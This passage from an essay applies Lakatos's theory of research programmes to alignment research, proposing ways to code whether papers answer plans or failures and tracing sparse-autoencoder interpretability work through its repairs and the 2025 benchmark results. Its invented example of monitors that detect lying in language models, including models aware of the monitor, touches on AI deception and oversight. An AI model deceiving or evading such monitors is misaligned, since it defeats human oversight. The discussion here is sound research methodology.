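Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, applied the same standard to the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain, and judged that field "highly progressive". These networks consist of many simple connected units and learn by adjusting the strength of the connections. They took the field's hard core to be the claim that such networks are the best way to understand how the brain computes and learns. The protective belt contains particular hypotheses, such as the claim that a certain kind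 of network works like human vision.

Their main evidence is the history of models of vision. An early model, HMAX, reproduced the responses of some cells in the visual cortex but could not recognise objects in ordinary photographs. In the 2010s researchers trained convolutional networks, which detect the same features everywhere in an image, on large collections of photographs. These networks could recognise objects, and activity in their layers resembled activity along one of the brain's main visual pathways.

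Critics then pointed out that the networks needed huge numbers of labelled examples, that slight changes to an image could make them misclassify it, and that they made different mistakes from people on degraded images. Signals in these networks also travelled in one direction, whereas the brain has feedback connections. Researchers added feedback and found that the new networks captured how brain responses change over time. They also trained networks without labels, and these matched brain activity about as well as the earlier ones.

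Most of this history consists of answers to objections, which Doerig and colleagues describe as "signposts" towards better models, as opposed to "roadblocks". By Vasquez's first sign, it might look like a series of repairs. The models' new predictions are therefore the more important evidence, and two of them are impressive. Researchers used networks to design artificial images that made chosen neurons fire more strongly than natural images had. Another group used a trained network to derive a few dimensions along which objects differ, then found that cells in a macaque's visual cortex respond along these dimensions, including cells in an area where nobody had found a clear pattern before. These results go beyond answering objections, and Vasquez said he could not find results of that kind in realism.

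The verdict still needs some caution, because most of the authors were appraising a programme they work in, and they acknowledge that their examples lean towards vision. They also report that networks that perform better on engineering tasks no longer predict the firing of neurons better. Agreement between networks and brains has also been falling in recent years when researchers account for the order of the brain's processing stages. Doerig and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists should build their own models instead of borrowing them from engineers. A critic could cite the same findings as evidence that the programme is in decline.

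None of the criticisms they discuss turns out to be a roadblock. One is that people reason with symbols and structured rules, which current networks do not handle in the same way. Part of their answer is that mathematicians have proved that neural networks can in principle approximate any such system. This protects the hard core, which Lakatos allowed. But networks this flexible are compatible with whatever psychologists find, so the answer is not evidence of progress. Their account of how people have built networks to handle symbols is better evidence, if those networks also predict something new about the brain.

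Machine learning adds a further difficulty because many of its researchers are committed to a kind of model rather than a theory. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that such a commitment is much like a research programme. It guides which problems researchers choose, and when something fails, they adjust the model's settings or blame a shortage of data or computing power. Researchers committed to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, also work on its weaknesses. These include causal and logical reasoning, where other kinds of model are often better. So a paper on causal reasoning may both respond to a known weakness and carry out a plan to extend the method.

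Dotan and Milli also argue that a successful kind of model changes the tests researchers use to judge it. After a deep learning system succeeded in the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012, the field moved towards tests with plenty of data and computing power, the conditions in which deep learning does best. Anyone who judges a machine learning programme by its benchmark scores may therefore be using a standard that the programme helped set.

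### Sorting citations by machine

Vasquez read a small number of prominent works closely, so Walt could reply that he had left out too many others. A computer can process every paper in a field. One computational method, *citation-function classification*, sorts citations by their purpose in the citing paper.

A program first finds each citation and the sentences around it. People label a sample of the citations as, for example, background, a reason for doing the study, a method the study uses or extends, a comparison, or a criticism. A model learns from these examples which wording goes with which label and then labels the rest. Older classifiers rely heavily on cue phrases such as "in contrast to" and on the section where the citation appears. A researcher can instead give a large language model definitions of the labels to apply, but she still needs citations labelled by people to find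 out how often it is right.

The overall percentage of correct labels can be misleading when one label is rare. Suppose that 300 of a field's 10,000 citations are critical, and a classifier finds 240 of them but also wrongly marks 388 (4 per cent) of the other 9,700. Over 95 per cent of its labels are correct, but only 38 per cent of the 628 citations it marked as critical really are. A classifier that never marked anything as critical would be right 97 per cent of the time. For each label, researchers therefore report *precision*, the share of citations given the label that should have it (here 38 per cent), and *recall*, the share of citations needing the label that received it (here 80 per cent). They often combine the two as F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum (here about 0.52).

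Even a correct label may reveal little about how a paper came about. *科學研究綱領方法論在國際關係學門的誤用*, a Chinese-language article on the misuse of Lakatos in international relations, reports a count that Elman and Elman made by hand. They found 100 journal articles from 1971 to 1997 that discussed international relations or foreign policy and cited Lakatos. Of these, 84 cited him without discussing what his approach had to offer, and could have dropped the citation without affecting their argument. A count of citations alone would have greatly exaggerated his influence on the field.

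Critical citations, usually called *negative citations*, can't by themselves show how far critics direct a field, because a negative citation shows only that the authors knew of a work and found fault with it. They may have chosen their problem years earlier and added the citation when a referee asked for it. They may mention a rival's result to explain why their own method is different, or mention a criticism of their programme to dismiss it and carry on as planned.

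The opposite error is also possible, because authors who respond to a failure often cite the failed theory politely. Walt presented his work as a refinement of balance-of-power theory, and a classifier would probably label his citation of Waltz as an extension. But Vasquez thought the work was an attempt to absorb a refutation.

A citation may be labelled correctly while the origin of the problem remains in dispute. Christensen and Snyder begin their 1990 article by criticising Waltz because his theory makes no definite prediction about how states balance when there are several great powers. They said they were filling a gap in the theory, but Vasquez thought they wanted to explain away the failure to balance in the 1930s. The citation is negative on either reading, so we need evidence about where the problem came from to choose between them.

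## What would show where an alignment agenda's problems came from?

Some of this evidence comes from dates. If researchers working on an agenda wrote down a problem before anyone found the failure it concerns, the problem did not come from that failure. Alignment researchers publish lists of problems in agenda documents, in posts about open questions and at the end of papers.

Nobody seems to have published a count of this kind for an alignment agenda. The following procedure is therefore untried, and careful readers may disagree about individual papers:

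1. Fix the agenda's boundary and the period before reading the papers closely.
2. Collect the agenda's dated plans.
3. List its papers.
4. Classify the origin of each paper's main problem.
5. Check each paper for content gain, meaning a new testable claim that goes beyond the repair or result itself and that later work confirms.

### Boundary, period and plans

Anyone who counts papers has to decide whose papers to count, and Vasquez's critics showed how easily a dispute about the grouping can overshadow the verdict. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly survey of the field, sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 agendas. Its *Methodology* explains that similar methods, similar aims or social ties among leaders and collaborators can make something an agenda. It describes Anthropic's work on circuits as very coherent and contrasts it with "iterative alignment", the huge,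 leaderless effort to improve models by adjusting their outputs. The procedure suits the circuits work much better, since an effort without leaders is unlikely to have a common plan.

A workable rule is to include a paper if it uses the agenda's method for the agenda's aim and builds on an earlier paper in the series. It helps to count twice, once for papers by the founders and their co-authors and once for all papers that meet the rule. If newcomers choose their problems differently from the founders, a single count won't show it.

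The period should begin with the first dated plan and end about two years before the count. Without that gap, the newest papers would seem to have no content gain only because nobody has had time to test their claims.

A plan counts as evidence only if its authors published it before the work began. Authors edit online posts, so the reader needs a copy archived before then. The plan must also be specific. The *Orthodox Problems* page of the survey Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety matches agendas to a list of core problems that the researcher known as davidad published in August 2023. It places 24 agendas under the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, so a plan that promised only to "work on specifying human values" would fit papers from any of them.

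To check whether an agenda's plan is too vague to use, a researcher can mix ten problems from the agenda's papers with ten decoys from other agendas, then ask a reader who knows neither set to pick the ones that the plan names. If the reader picks as many decoys as real problems, the plan is too vague.

### Five origins of a problem

A paper's main problem is the question that its central result answers. It can have one of five origins:

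| Origin | Test | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Named in a dated plan | A reader of the plan could have predicted the paper's question | Self-set |
| Difficulty met in carrying out the plan | The authors could not finish a planned item without solving this problem, and no claim that members had put forward as true had failed | Self-set |
| Negative result found by members | A result contradicted a claim that members had put forward as true, the paper takes up that failure, and the finder had already published in the agenda | Reactive |
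| Negative result found by outsiders | The same, but the finder had not published in the agenda | Reactive |
| Outside occasion | Neither a plan nor a negative result led to the question, and something else did, such as a new model, a funding call or convenience | Neither |

An invented agenda shows how the tests work. Its members build monitors, small programs that read a language model's internal activity and report whether the model is lying. In 2020, they planned to detect lies first in single sentences, then in conversations, then in models that know about the monitor.

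A paper that extends the monitor to conversations comes from the plan. If long conversations produce too much data to store and the team writes a paper on compressing it, the origin is a difficulty met on the way. If the team then discovers that its monitor, which it had said detects lying, mostly detects the topics of the lies in its training data, a paper on that failure is reactive, and its origin is a negative result found by members. If a group at another university had made the discovery, the origin would be a negative result found by outsiders. If a company releases a new model and the team tries the monitor on it because the model is free to download, the origin is an outside occasion.

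Some problems pass more than one test. When a failure leads members to rewrite their plan, the coder (the person classifying the papers) should use the plan from before the failure. Otherwise members could make every repair count as a self-set problem by publishing a new plan each year. When the coder cannot tell from the evidence which of two origins is correct, they should record both and calculate the results each way.

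### Trying the scheme on Newton

Newton's six changes to his model of the solar system provide a check. Lakatos treated three of them as steps in the plan and two as answers to theoretical difficulties, so those five are self-set. The sixth, to bulging planets, followed a close look at the facts, and a coder would probably call it a response to a negative result found by a member. But a spinning planet that isn't perfectly rigid will bulge at its equator, so Newton could also have reached this change from the plan. A second coder might therefore count all six as self-set.

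The tests apply to claims that members had put forward as true, and the fixed sun shows why. For simplicity, Newton assumed that the sun was fixed, but he never claimed that it was. His third law contradicted this assumption, so a simpler test based on any contradiction of the current model would classify the change as reactive, even though it is one of Lakatos's clearest examples of a problem that came from theory.

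In Newton's case, Lakatos inferred the plan from the order of the models and cited no list that Newton had written in advance. Under the strict test, the three changes that Lakatos attributed to the plan would therefore have no origin. An alignment agenda without a dated plan raises the same problem. A coder who infers the plan from the papers will find that the papers follow it, because the plan came from them.

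### Forty invented papers

Suppose the agenda on lie-detecting monitors produced 40 papers, and a coder classifies 18 as self-set, 14 as reactive and 8 as outside occasions. The *reactive share* is the fraction of all papers whose main problem is reactive, here 14/40, or 35 per cent.

The denominator includes eight papers with outside occasions. Without them, the reactive share would be 14/32, or 44 per cent. A new funding scheme that brought in many such papers would lower the share even if the original members worked exactly as before, so the three counts should always appear alongside the percentage.

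With only 40 papers, chance could move the share a good deal. The 95 per cent *Wilson interval* gives a range for the underlying share *p*. It includes every value of *p* for which the observed 0.35 lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.35 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/40)

Solving this shows that the count is compatible with failures prompting anywhere from about 22 to 50 per cent of an agenda's papers.

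The 40 papers are the agenda's whole output, not a random sample, so the interval makes sense only if we think of them as the result of a process that could have turned out differently. The calculation also assumes that the papers are independent, which they rarely are. If one failure prompted seven of the 14 reactive papers, the interval is too narrow.

There is also no threshold at which a reactive share becomes bad. A change over time means more, because a degenerating programme must once have done better. But even a large rise could be due to chance. If 4 of the first 20 papers and 10 of the last 20 are reactive, the share has risen from 20 to 50 per cent. If the 14 reactive papers had been split between the two halves at random, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about one time in ten.

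A second coder should classify the same papers without seeing the first coder's answers. Suppose she calls 16 of them reactive, and the two agree on 32 of the 40 about whether the problem is reactive or not:

| | Second coder: reactive | Second coder: not reactive |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: reactive | 11 | 3 |
| First coder: not reactive | 5 | 21 |

They agree on 80 per cent of the papers, but they would agree on many by luck. If they handed out their labels at random in the same proportions, both would say "reactive" for 0.35 × 0.40 = 14 per cent of the papers and "not reactive" for 0.65 × 0.60 = 39 per cent. That makes 53 per cent agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

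κ = (0.80 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By the usual rules of thumb, 0.57 is moderate. Both coders call 11 papers reactive and at least one calls 19 reactive, so the share could be anywhere from 28 to 48 per cent, depending on how they settle their disagreements. That range is nearly as wide as the Wilson interval, and collecting more papers would not narrow it. The coders would need clearer tests or better evidence about each paper.

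### Setting origin against content gain

Suppose 5 of the 14 reactive papers show content gain. To see what this requires, consider two responses to the failure of the monitor that had learned to detect topics instead of lies. One team adds a filter that removes the misleading topics. The monitor works again on the old examples, but the team has claimed nothing new. Another team proposes that the monitor failed because all the lies it was trained on came from a few topics. This team predicts that a monitor trained on varied lies will also work in a language absent from its training data, and a later group confirms this. Only the second team's paper shows content gain.

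Five out of 14 is 36 per cent, with a Wilson interval of about 16 to 61 per cent, so the figure is very rough. It also means little without a comparison. If 7 of the 18 self-set papers show content gain, or 39 per cent, the members learned about as much from their failures as from their plan. Setting origin against content gain, and leaving out the 8 outside occasions, gives this table:

| | Content gain | No content gain |
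|---|---|---|
| **Self-set** | 7 papers: the plan leads to new knowledge | 11 papers: normal in a plan's early stages, like Newton's first models |
| **Reactive** | 5 papers: a failure leads to new knowledge, as Uranus led to Neptune | 9 papers: repairs with nothing further to show, like the change from *m*² to *m*(*m*+1) |

Only the nine papers in the last cell suggest degeneration. Papers with content gain count as progress in Lakatos's sense, wherever their problems came from. If a paper addresses a self-set problem and has no content gain, it may still be a step toward later gains, as Newton's work on solid planets was. A repair is different because the researchers had already made a claim that failed. If the repair only restores that claim, they have learned nothing more about the world than the failure had taught them.

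The followers of Descartes complicate this, because they kept to their plan and still found nothing new. An alignment agenda should be judged the same way if its papers on problems it set itself add no new content for decades. But neither a single paper nor a count of papers over a few years can distinguish such an agenda from one that is slow to produce results.

The nine papers also need sorting. Suppose four contain no new claim, two contain a new claim that later tests contradicted, and three contain a new claim that nobody has tested. In Lakatos's numbering, the first four are ad hoc₁ and the next two are ad hoc₂. The last three are undecided, and if their claims pass testing, the number of reactive papers with content gain could rise from five to eight. Critics should count only the first six papers against the agenda, and its defenders should test the claims in the other three.

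### Problems chosen because they are easy

Some alignment researchers think that neither plans nor failures explain why researchers choose most of their problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) compares much of the field to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argues that most researchers work on easy problems, whether or not solving them is necessary for safe AI.

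His main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. He gets some small results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. His output is easy to see, but it is hard to measure whether it makes AI safer. As this happens across the field, the people who remain are mostly those who chose easy problems.

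Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. Researchers who glimpse a hard problem and see no way to start on it turn back to an easier one by reflex, and justify the choice afterwards. They may introduce a simplifying assumption or say that an easier version will still be useful.

Richard Ngo worked on alignment at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, and has since become a critic of the field. In *What just happened?* (2026), he makes the related argument that researchers at the leading AI companies used safety arguments to justify work that money and prestige already favoured. One of his examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI system that could browse the internet. He remembers a colleague presenting it as alignment research, roughly on the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Ngo says it became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

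Ngo's larger example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Several researchers justified it as a first step towards ways of supervising systems more capable than people. He thinks the later steps mostly never came, and that their papers differ little from what someone who only wanted more capable models would have written.

If Wentworth and Ngo are right, many papers address problems that look self-set but were chosen for convenience. Neither counted papers, though. Wentworth says he takes the prevalence of streetlighting as given and wants to explain it. Ngo relies partly on memory and on what colleagues told him. His comparison also can't identify a paper's origin if a safety researcher and a product developer would have written the same paper.

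There are good replies to Wentworth too. One commenter who later reviewed *The Field of AI Alignment* thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, because a researcher should consider which problems she can solve. Wentworth concedes part of this, saying that the easy problems could still turn out to be the right ones under his selection model. Another reviewer found the post insightful but objected that people can do excellent alignment research by following well-developed curiosity, without working backwards from a goal. A problem found this way would count as an outside occasion among the five origins, so having many outside occasions isn't necessarily a bad sign.

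Like Wentworth's imagined researcher, Newton began with an easy, simplified problem, but he then removed the simplifications one by one. This suggests a test of an agenda's publication record. If later papers drop the simplifications of earlier ones, the easy problem was a first step. If a simplification remains after ten years and nobody has tried to do without it, Wentworth's explanation becomes more plausible.

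The coder should also list the planned problems that nobody took up. Suppose the monitor agenda's plan had listed ten problems and marked three as essential. If the 18 self-set papers cover six of the ten but none of the essential three, members have followed their plan only where it was easy, which the reactive share would not show.

### Sources of error

A paper's introduction is poor evidence of why its authors chose the problem. Authors often write it last, when they know the result and want to present one clear line of thought. They may present a repair as the next step of a plan, or planned work as an answer to a widely discussed criticism. A coder should look first at the dates of plans and negative results, then at early drafts, talks, progress notes and grant applications, and last at the introduction.

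Work at companies is harder to classify because companies may keep their plans private. Arb Research's yearly survey lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None" and adds that one researcher offers personal views. A team there could follow an internal plan exactly, and still none of its papers would pass the first test. A coder would probably classify the papers as outside occasions, or as reactive if they mention a failure. Ngo describes two other gaps of this kind. Around 2018 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote a long document arguing that progress would come from huge amounts of computing power, but never released it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that worked on the theory of alignment, at one point kept its research private by default for fear of speeding up AI. For such groups, reporting the origin as unknown is safer than guessing.

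Unpublished failures, such as Alice's months of work, distort the count in ways that are hard to predict. Suppose the monitor agenda had ten abandoned projects on top of its 40 papers. If all ten began as planned work, the reactive share would be 14/50, or 28 per cent. If all ten were attempted repairs, it would be 24/50, or 48 per cent. The effect on content gain is easier to predict, because abandoned projects rarely produce any. With ten failed repairs, content gain would fall from 5 in 14 reactive projects to 5 in 24, or 21 per cent.

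The literature also has gaps where researchers chose to hold back. In a reply to *What just happened?*, a commenter recalled that in early 2023 the research group ACS discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their working. The group published nothing about these ideas and turned to other questions, while groups that made the opposite choice produced papers. According to the commenter, ACS then had trouble keeping staff and getting funding, since people get almost no credit "for steps not taken".

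Some members become critics, as Ngo did. The simplest rule is to classify a negative result by whether the finder belonged to the agenda when he found it, so a researcher who refutes one of an agenda's claims three years after leaving counts as an outsider. A different rule would move papers between the two reactive origins without changing the reactive share, but it would change the answer to whether members look for their own mistakes. Former members may also know about failures that their old team never published, so a refutation that seems to come from outside may repeat something members had already found.

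### Collections of alignment papers

The list of papers can start from an existing dataset. In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) shared a collection of alignment writing from several media, including informal posts. They sorted the texts by similarity into five clusters and trained a classifier to find relevant work they had missed. Its AUC was 0.75, which means that if it scores one relevant and one irrelevant text, the relevant one gets the higher score about three times in four. The classifier can suggest candidates, but it isn't accurate enough to decide what belongs. The dataset covers arXiv preprints poorly after 2019, so it suits the field's early years best. The clusters can't replace a boundary rule, because two teams may use the same vocabulary for rival projects, and one agenda may include both proofs and experiments that read quite differently.

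*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, groups papers by their citations instead. It covers robustness, interpretability and reward learning. These areas are much broader than an agenda, but a reader can use the clusters to find academic papers that never appeared on the forums where alignment researchers post.

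For recent work, the most useful collection is the yearly Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety. For the 2025 edition, the compilers searched arXiv for key terms, went through the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and read posts on the main forums. They also list inactive agendas, which helps readers find projects that ended without a paper. Each entry includes a short "theory of change". The entry *Pragmatic interpretability*, for example, describes work that applies simple interpretability tools to practical safety problems. The compilers drafted their taxonomy after the papers had appeared, so these summaries can't serve as plans dated before the work.

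Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety acknowledges most of the survey's other limits. The compilers used only public information and mostly captured work that was easy to write up as a paper. They think their coverage of technical criticism is probably "severely lacking", so a coder who relied on it would miss negative results and underestimate the reactive share. The survey also grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025. The compilers estimate that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year, which would have brought the total to only about 360, and most of the remaining links came from a more thorough search. A difference in the reactive share between editions could therefore be due to the search rather than to a change in the research.

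Readers should also open every link. A commenter on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* reported that one entry listed three papers under titles that did not exist, though the links were correct, and included a critique that seemed to be invented. The commenter suspected that a language model had made these errors. The compilers had used language models for some tasks and checked the results by hand.

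Agendas also differ in size. Between the end of November 2024 and the end of November 2025, the compilers listed 44 outputs for sparse coding, the line of work that includes sparse autoencoders, and 6 for debate. If 2 of those 6 were reactive, the Wilson interval for the reactive share would run from 10 to 70 per cent, so a count for debate should cover several years. The compilers revise their categories every year, so anyone who combines editions has to sort the papers again by a single rule.

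## Did research on sparse autoencoders follow its own plan or its critics?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break another network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. It is a tool of *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by studying its internals. This research is a good test case because the people who started it wrote down their next steps before taking them, and because researchers in the program later published damaging results about their own method.

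### Superposition and the plan to undo it

A network processes its input in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron responds more or less strongly to a given input, and the responses of all the neurons in a layer form a list of numbers called the layer's *activations*.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks. First, the basic units are *features*, meaningful properties of the input such as a curve or a dog's head, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Second, weights connect features into *circuits* that researchers can read as small algorithms. Third, similar features and circuits form in different networks. The team, then at OpenAI, called the claims speculative and thought their field resembled sciences that Kuhn described as not yet having a paradigm. The claims about features and circuits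 are the best candidates for the agenda's hard core, since most later researchers kept them while changing their methods many times.

*Zoom In* also described the difficulty that some neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a researcher has 25 possible connections to disentangle. Olah and colleagues traced one source of the problem in the same network. A neuron in one layer detected cars, but the next layer spread this feature over neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this *superposition* and suggested that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. They hoped to resolve polysemantic neurons either by "unfolding"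 a trained network into pure features or by training networks without such neurons.

Two years later, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the problem in networks small enough to understand completely. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which Olah had joined. Their model squeezes a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* and then tries to recover it:

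*h* = *Wx*,  *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a network stores two features in one number, *h*, the first as +1 and the second as −1. Then *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and with *b* = 0 the network recovers *x*₁ as ReLU(*h*) and *x*₂ as ReLU(−*h*). An input with only the first feature gives *h* = 1, which the network correctly recovers as (1, 0). An input with both gives *h* = 0, which the network recovers as (0, 0), losing both features. But if each feature appears independently in one input out of a hundred, both appear together in only one out of ten thousand. Storing two features in one number is therefore worth the occasional error when features are rare.

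The networks learned such arrangements in training. A network with 20 features and 5 numbers to store them in kept only the five most important features when all 20 were common. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap.

Elhage and colleagues then named three ways to deal with superposition in real models:

- train models that do not have it;
- take an ordinary trained model and search its activations for an *overcomplete basis*, a set of feature directions larger than the number of neurons;
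- combine the two.

"Toy Models of Superposition" described the search for an overcomplete basis as a fairly standard problem of sparse coding, also called dictionary learning. The goal was a complete list of a model's features, because it might let someone show, for example, that no feature linked to deception takes part in certain circuits. The paper also warned that all three of its proposed approaches to superposition looked very difficult for large language models.

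This plan was on record by 2022, and it was specific enough that a reader then could have predicted papers that apply dictionary learning to a language model. The author notes to *Toy Models of Superposition* suggest that the plan came from inside the team, since they credit one member with brainstorming extensively about ways to solve superposition. The team also cited Lakatos in a note about why they didn't want to settle on a definition of "feature" too early.

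### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a layer's activations *h*, turns them into a much longer list *z*, and tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the standard form, written here with *h* for the activations:

*z* = σ(*hW*ₑₙ꜀ + *b*ₑₙ꜀),  *ĥ* = *zW*_dec + *b*_dec

Each entry of *z* is a *latent*, and researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature. The function σ sets most latents to zero. Each row of *W*_dec is the direction that its latent adds to the reconstruction *ĥ*. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

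*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ · *S*(*z*)

The first part measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activations. The second penalises it for using many latents at once, with a weight set by λ. Early SAEs used the *L*₁ penalty, which adds up the absolute values of all the latents. The penalty makes the SAE describe each input using a few latents from a large stock, when it could otherwise rebuild *h* from dense mixtures that mean nothing to a person.

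This training uses no labels. Afterwards, researchers usually show a language model examples of text on which a latent is active and ask it to describe what the examples have in common. They can also *steer* the original model by fixing a latent at a high value, and observe how the output changes.

### From small models to Claude

The technique behind sparse autoencoders is older than the agenda. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, traces them to decades of work on sparse coding, including Olshausen and Field's in 1996. The new step was to use sparse coding to address superposition in language models.

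Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues took this route in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023, as did Anthropic's team a month later in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The Anthropic team studied a one-layer language model and found several times as many interpretable features as the layer had neurons. They also reported trying all three approaches from 2022 and finding counterexamples that persuaded them that making a model's activity sparser would not be enough to prevent polysemantic neurons. So a failure helped them choose among routes that were already in the plan.

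In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's team extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages. When the researchers fixed this feature at a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations and identified itself as the bridge.

So far, this history fits Lakatos's picture of a strong programme. The plan implied that a layer contains more interpretable directions than it has neurons, two teams found such directions in small models, and further work found them in a large one. The weak point is the evidence that these directions are interpretable, which came largely from people and language models judging whether a latent's examples had something in common. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study from early 2025, lists practical successes from the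 same period, such as removing a bias from a classifier and stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code. But it notes that each success came from a detailed study of a single example, and that some studies tested SAEs against stronger alternatives than others did.

### Shrinkage, absorption and other repairs

While the SAEs grew, researchers found faults in them. Most of these faults come from the sparsity penalty.

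The *L*₁ penalty makes latents too weak, a problem known as *shrinkage*. Suppose a latent should have the value *a*, and its direction has length 1. Its actual value *z* then minimises (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which gives *z* = *a* − λ/2. With *a* = 10 and λ = 2, the latent comes out as 9. The penalty was meant to limit which latents are active, but it also lowers the values of those that are. Statisticians had long known this effect from other methods that use the same penalty. Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey described it in SAEs in early 2024, calling it "feature suppression". Sharkey had already worked on some of the first SAEs for language models, so a member of the agenda found the fault.

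Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published two fixes that year. Their *gated* SAE uses one calculation to determine whether a latent is active and another to set its value, and applies the penalty only to the first. Their *JumpReLU* SAE gives each latent a threshold θ, below which the latent is zero and above which it keeps its full value. They combined it with the *L*₀ penalty, which counts the active latents regardless of their size. In the example, the penalty is now λ for any nonzero *z*, so the loss is lowest at *z* = *a* whenever *a*² is greater than λ, and the shrinkage disappears.

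The same team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, found that the *L*₀ penalty has its own fault. It controls only the average rate at which latents are active. Four latents that are each active on 10 per cent of words receive the same penalty as one active on 37 per cent and three each active on 1 per cent, since both sets of rates add up to 40 per cent. In practice, some latents became active on a large share of all text and seemed to mean nothing in particular. The team added a term based on the square of each rate, which penalises very common latents more heavily. The squares add up to 0.04 for the even set and about 0.137 for the uneven one. The new term removed most of these very common latents but made the reconstruction slightly worse.

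*Feature absorption* is harder to repair. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), David Chanin and colleagues tested latents that seemed to represent a word's first letter. A latent for "starts with S" was active on most words that start with S but not on some others, such as "short", because the SAE's separate latent for "short" had absorbed the information about the first letter. An SAE that keeps this information separate has to activate both latents on "short", while an SAE that includes it in the "short" latent needs only one and rebuilds the activations equally well. The loss therefore favors general latents with exceptions, which makes an inactive latent unreliable evidence that a feature is absent.

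Bart Bussmann and colleagues responded in 2025 with *Matryoshka* SAEs, which divide the latents into nested groups, each containing the one before it. Each group must reconstruct the activations as well as possible without the latents outside it. The loss adds up ‖*h* − *ĥₖ*‖² over all the groups, where *ĥₖ* is the reconstruction from the *k*-th group. If a general latent in the first group fails to fire on "short", a specialised latent in a later group can't make up for it, because the first group must also reconstruct the activations alone. Smith and colleagues thought this fairly small change had made substantial progress on absorption.

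Each repair removed at least part of the fault it was meant to fix, but it is less clear that the repairs to shrinkage taught anyone more about language models. Researchers mostly judged new designs by how well they rebuilt activations for a given number of active latents. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by members of the agenda, warns that this score may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. DeepMind researchers later agreed in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, writing that they didn't know how to interpret a smaller but still nonzero error and that they would have progressed much faster if they had measured progress differently.

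### The damaging results of 2025

Several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods at about the same time. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used SAEs that DeepMind had released for Google's Gemma 2 model, and tested 500 concepts at each of four places in two versions of the model. They gave the rival methods 144 labelled examples per concept and set two tasks. In *detection*, a method has to recognise text that contains the concept. In *steering*, it has to make the model include the concept in an answer that is still fluent and relevant. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance and inclusion of the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

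| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method by Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE latent chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

AUROC is another name for AUC, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two rows suggest that the SAEs often contained a latent that tracked the concept, but the automatic label pointed to a different one. Wu and colleagues say the labels are partly to blame. However, a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection, so the SAEs' 0.917 isn't impressive. Selecting latents better also didn't improve steering.

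Jørgensen and Hansen answered these results in 2026. They matched latents to user tags on Stack Exchange posts and kept only latents with a strong effect on the model's output. With these latents, steering came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 on AxBench, but still fell short of prompting. The comparison is not quite even, because they kept the 50 best-matched pairs of latent and tag that passed their filters, while AxBench sampled concepts regardless of how well the SAE represented them. They also say that AxBench used a single steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose one for each concept. The rebuttal therefore shows that some latents steer well, which is compatible with the finding that an average latent with an automatic label does not.

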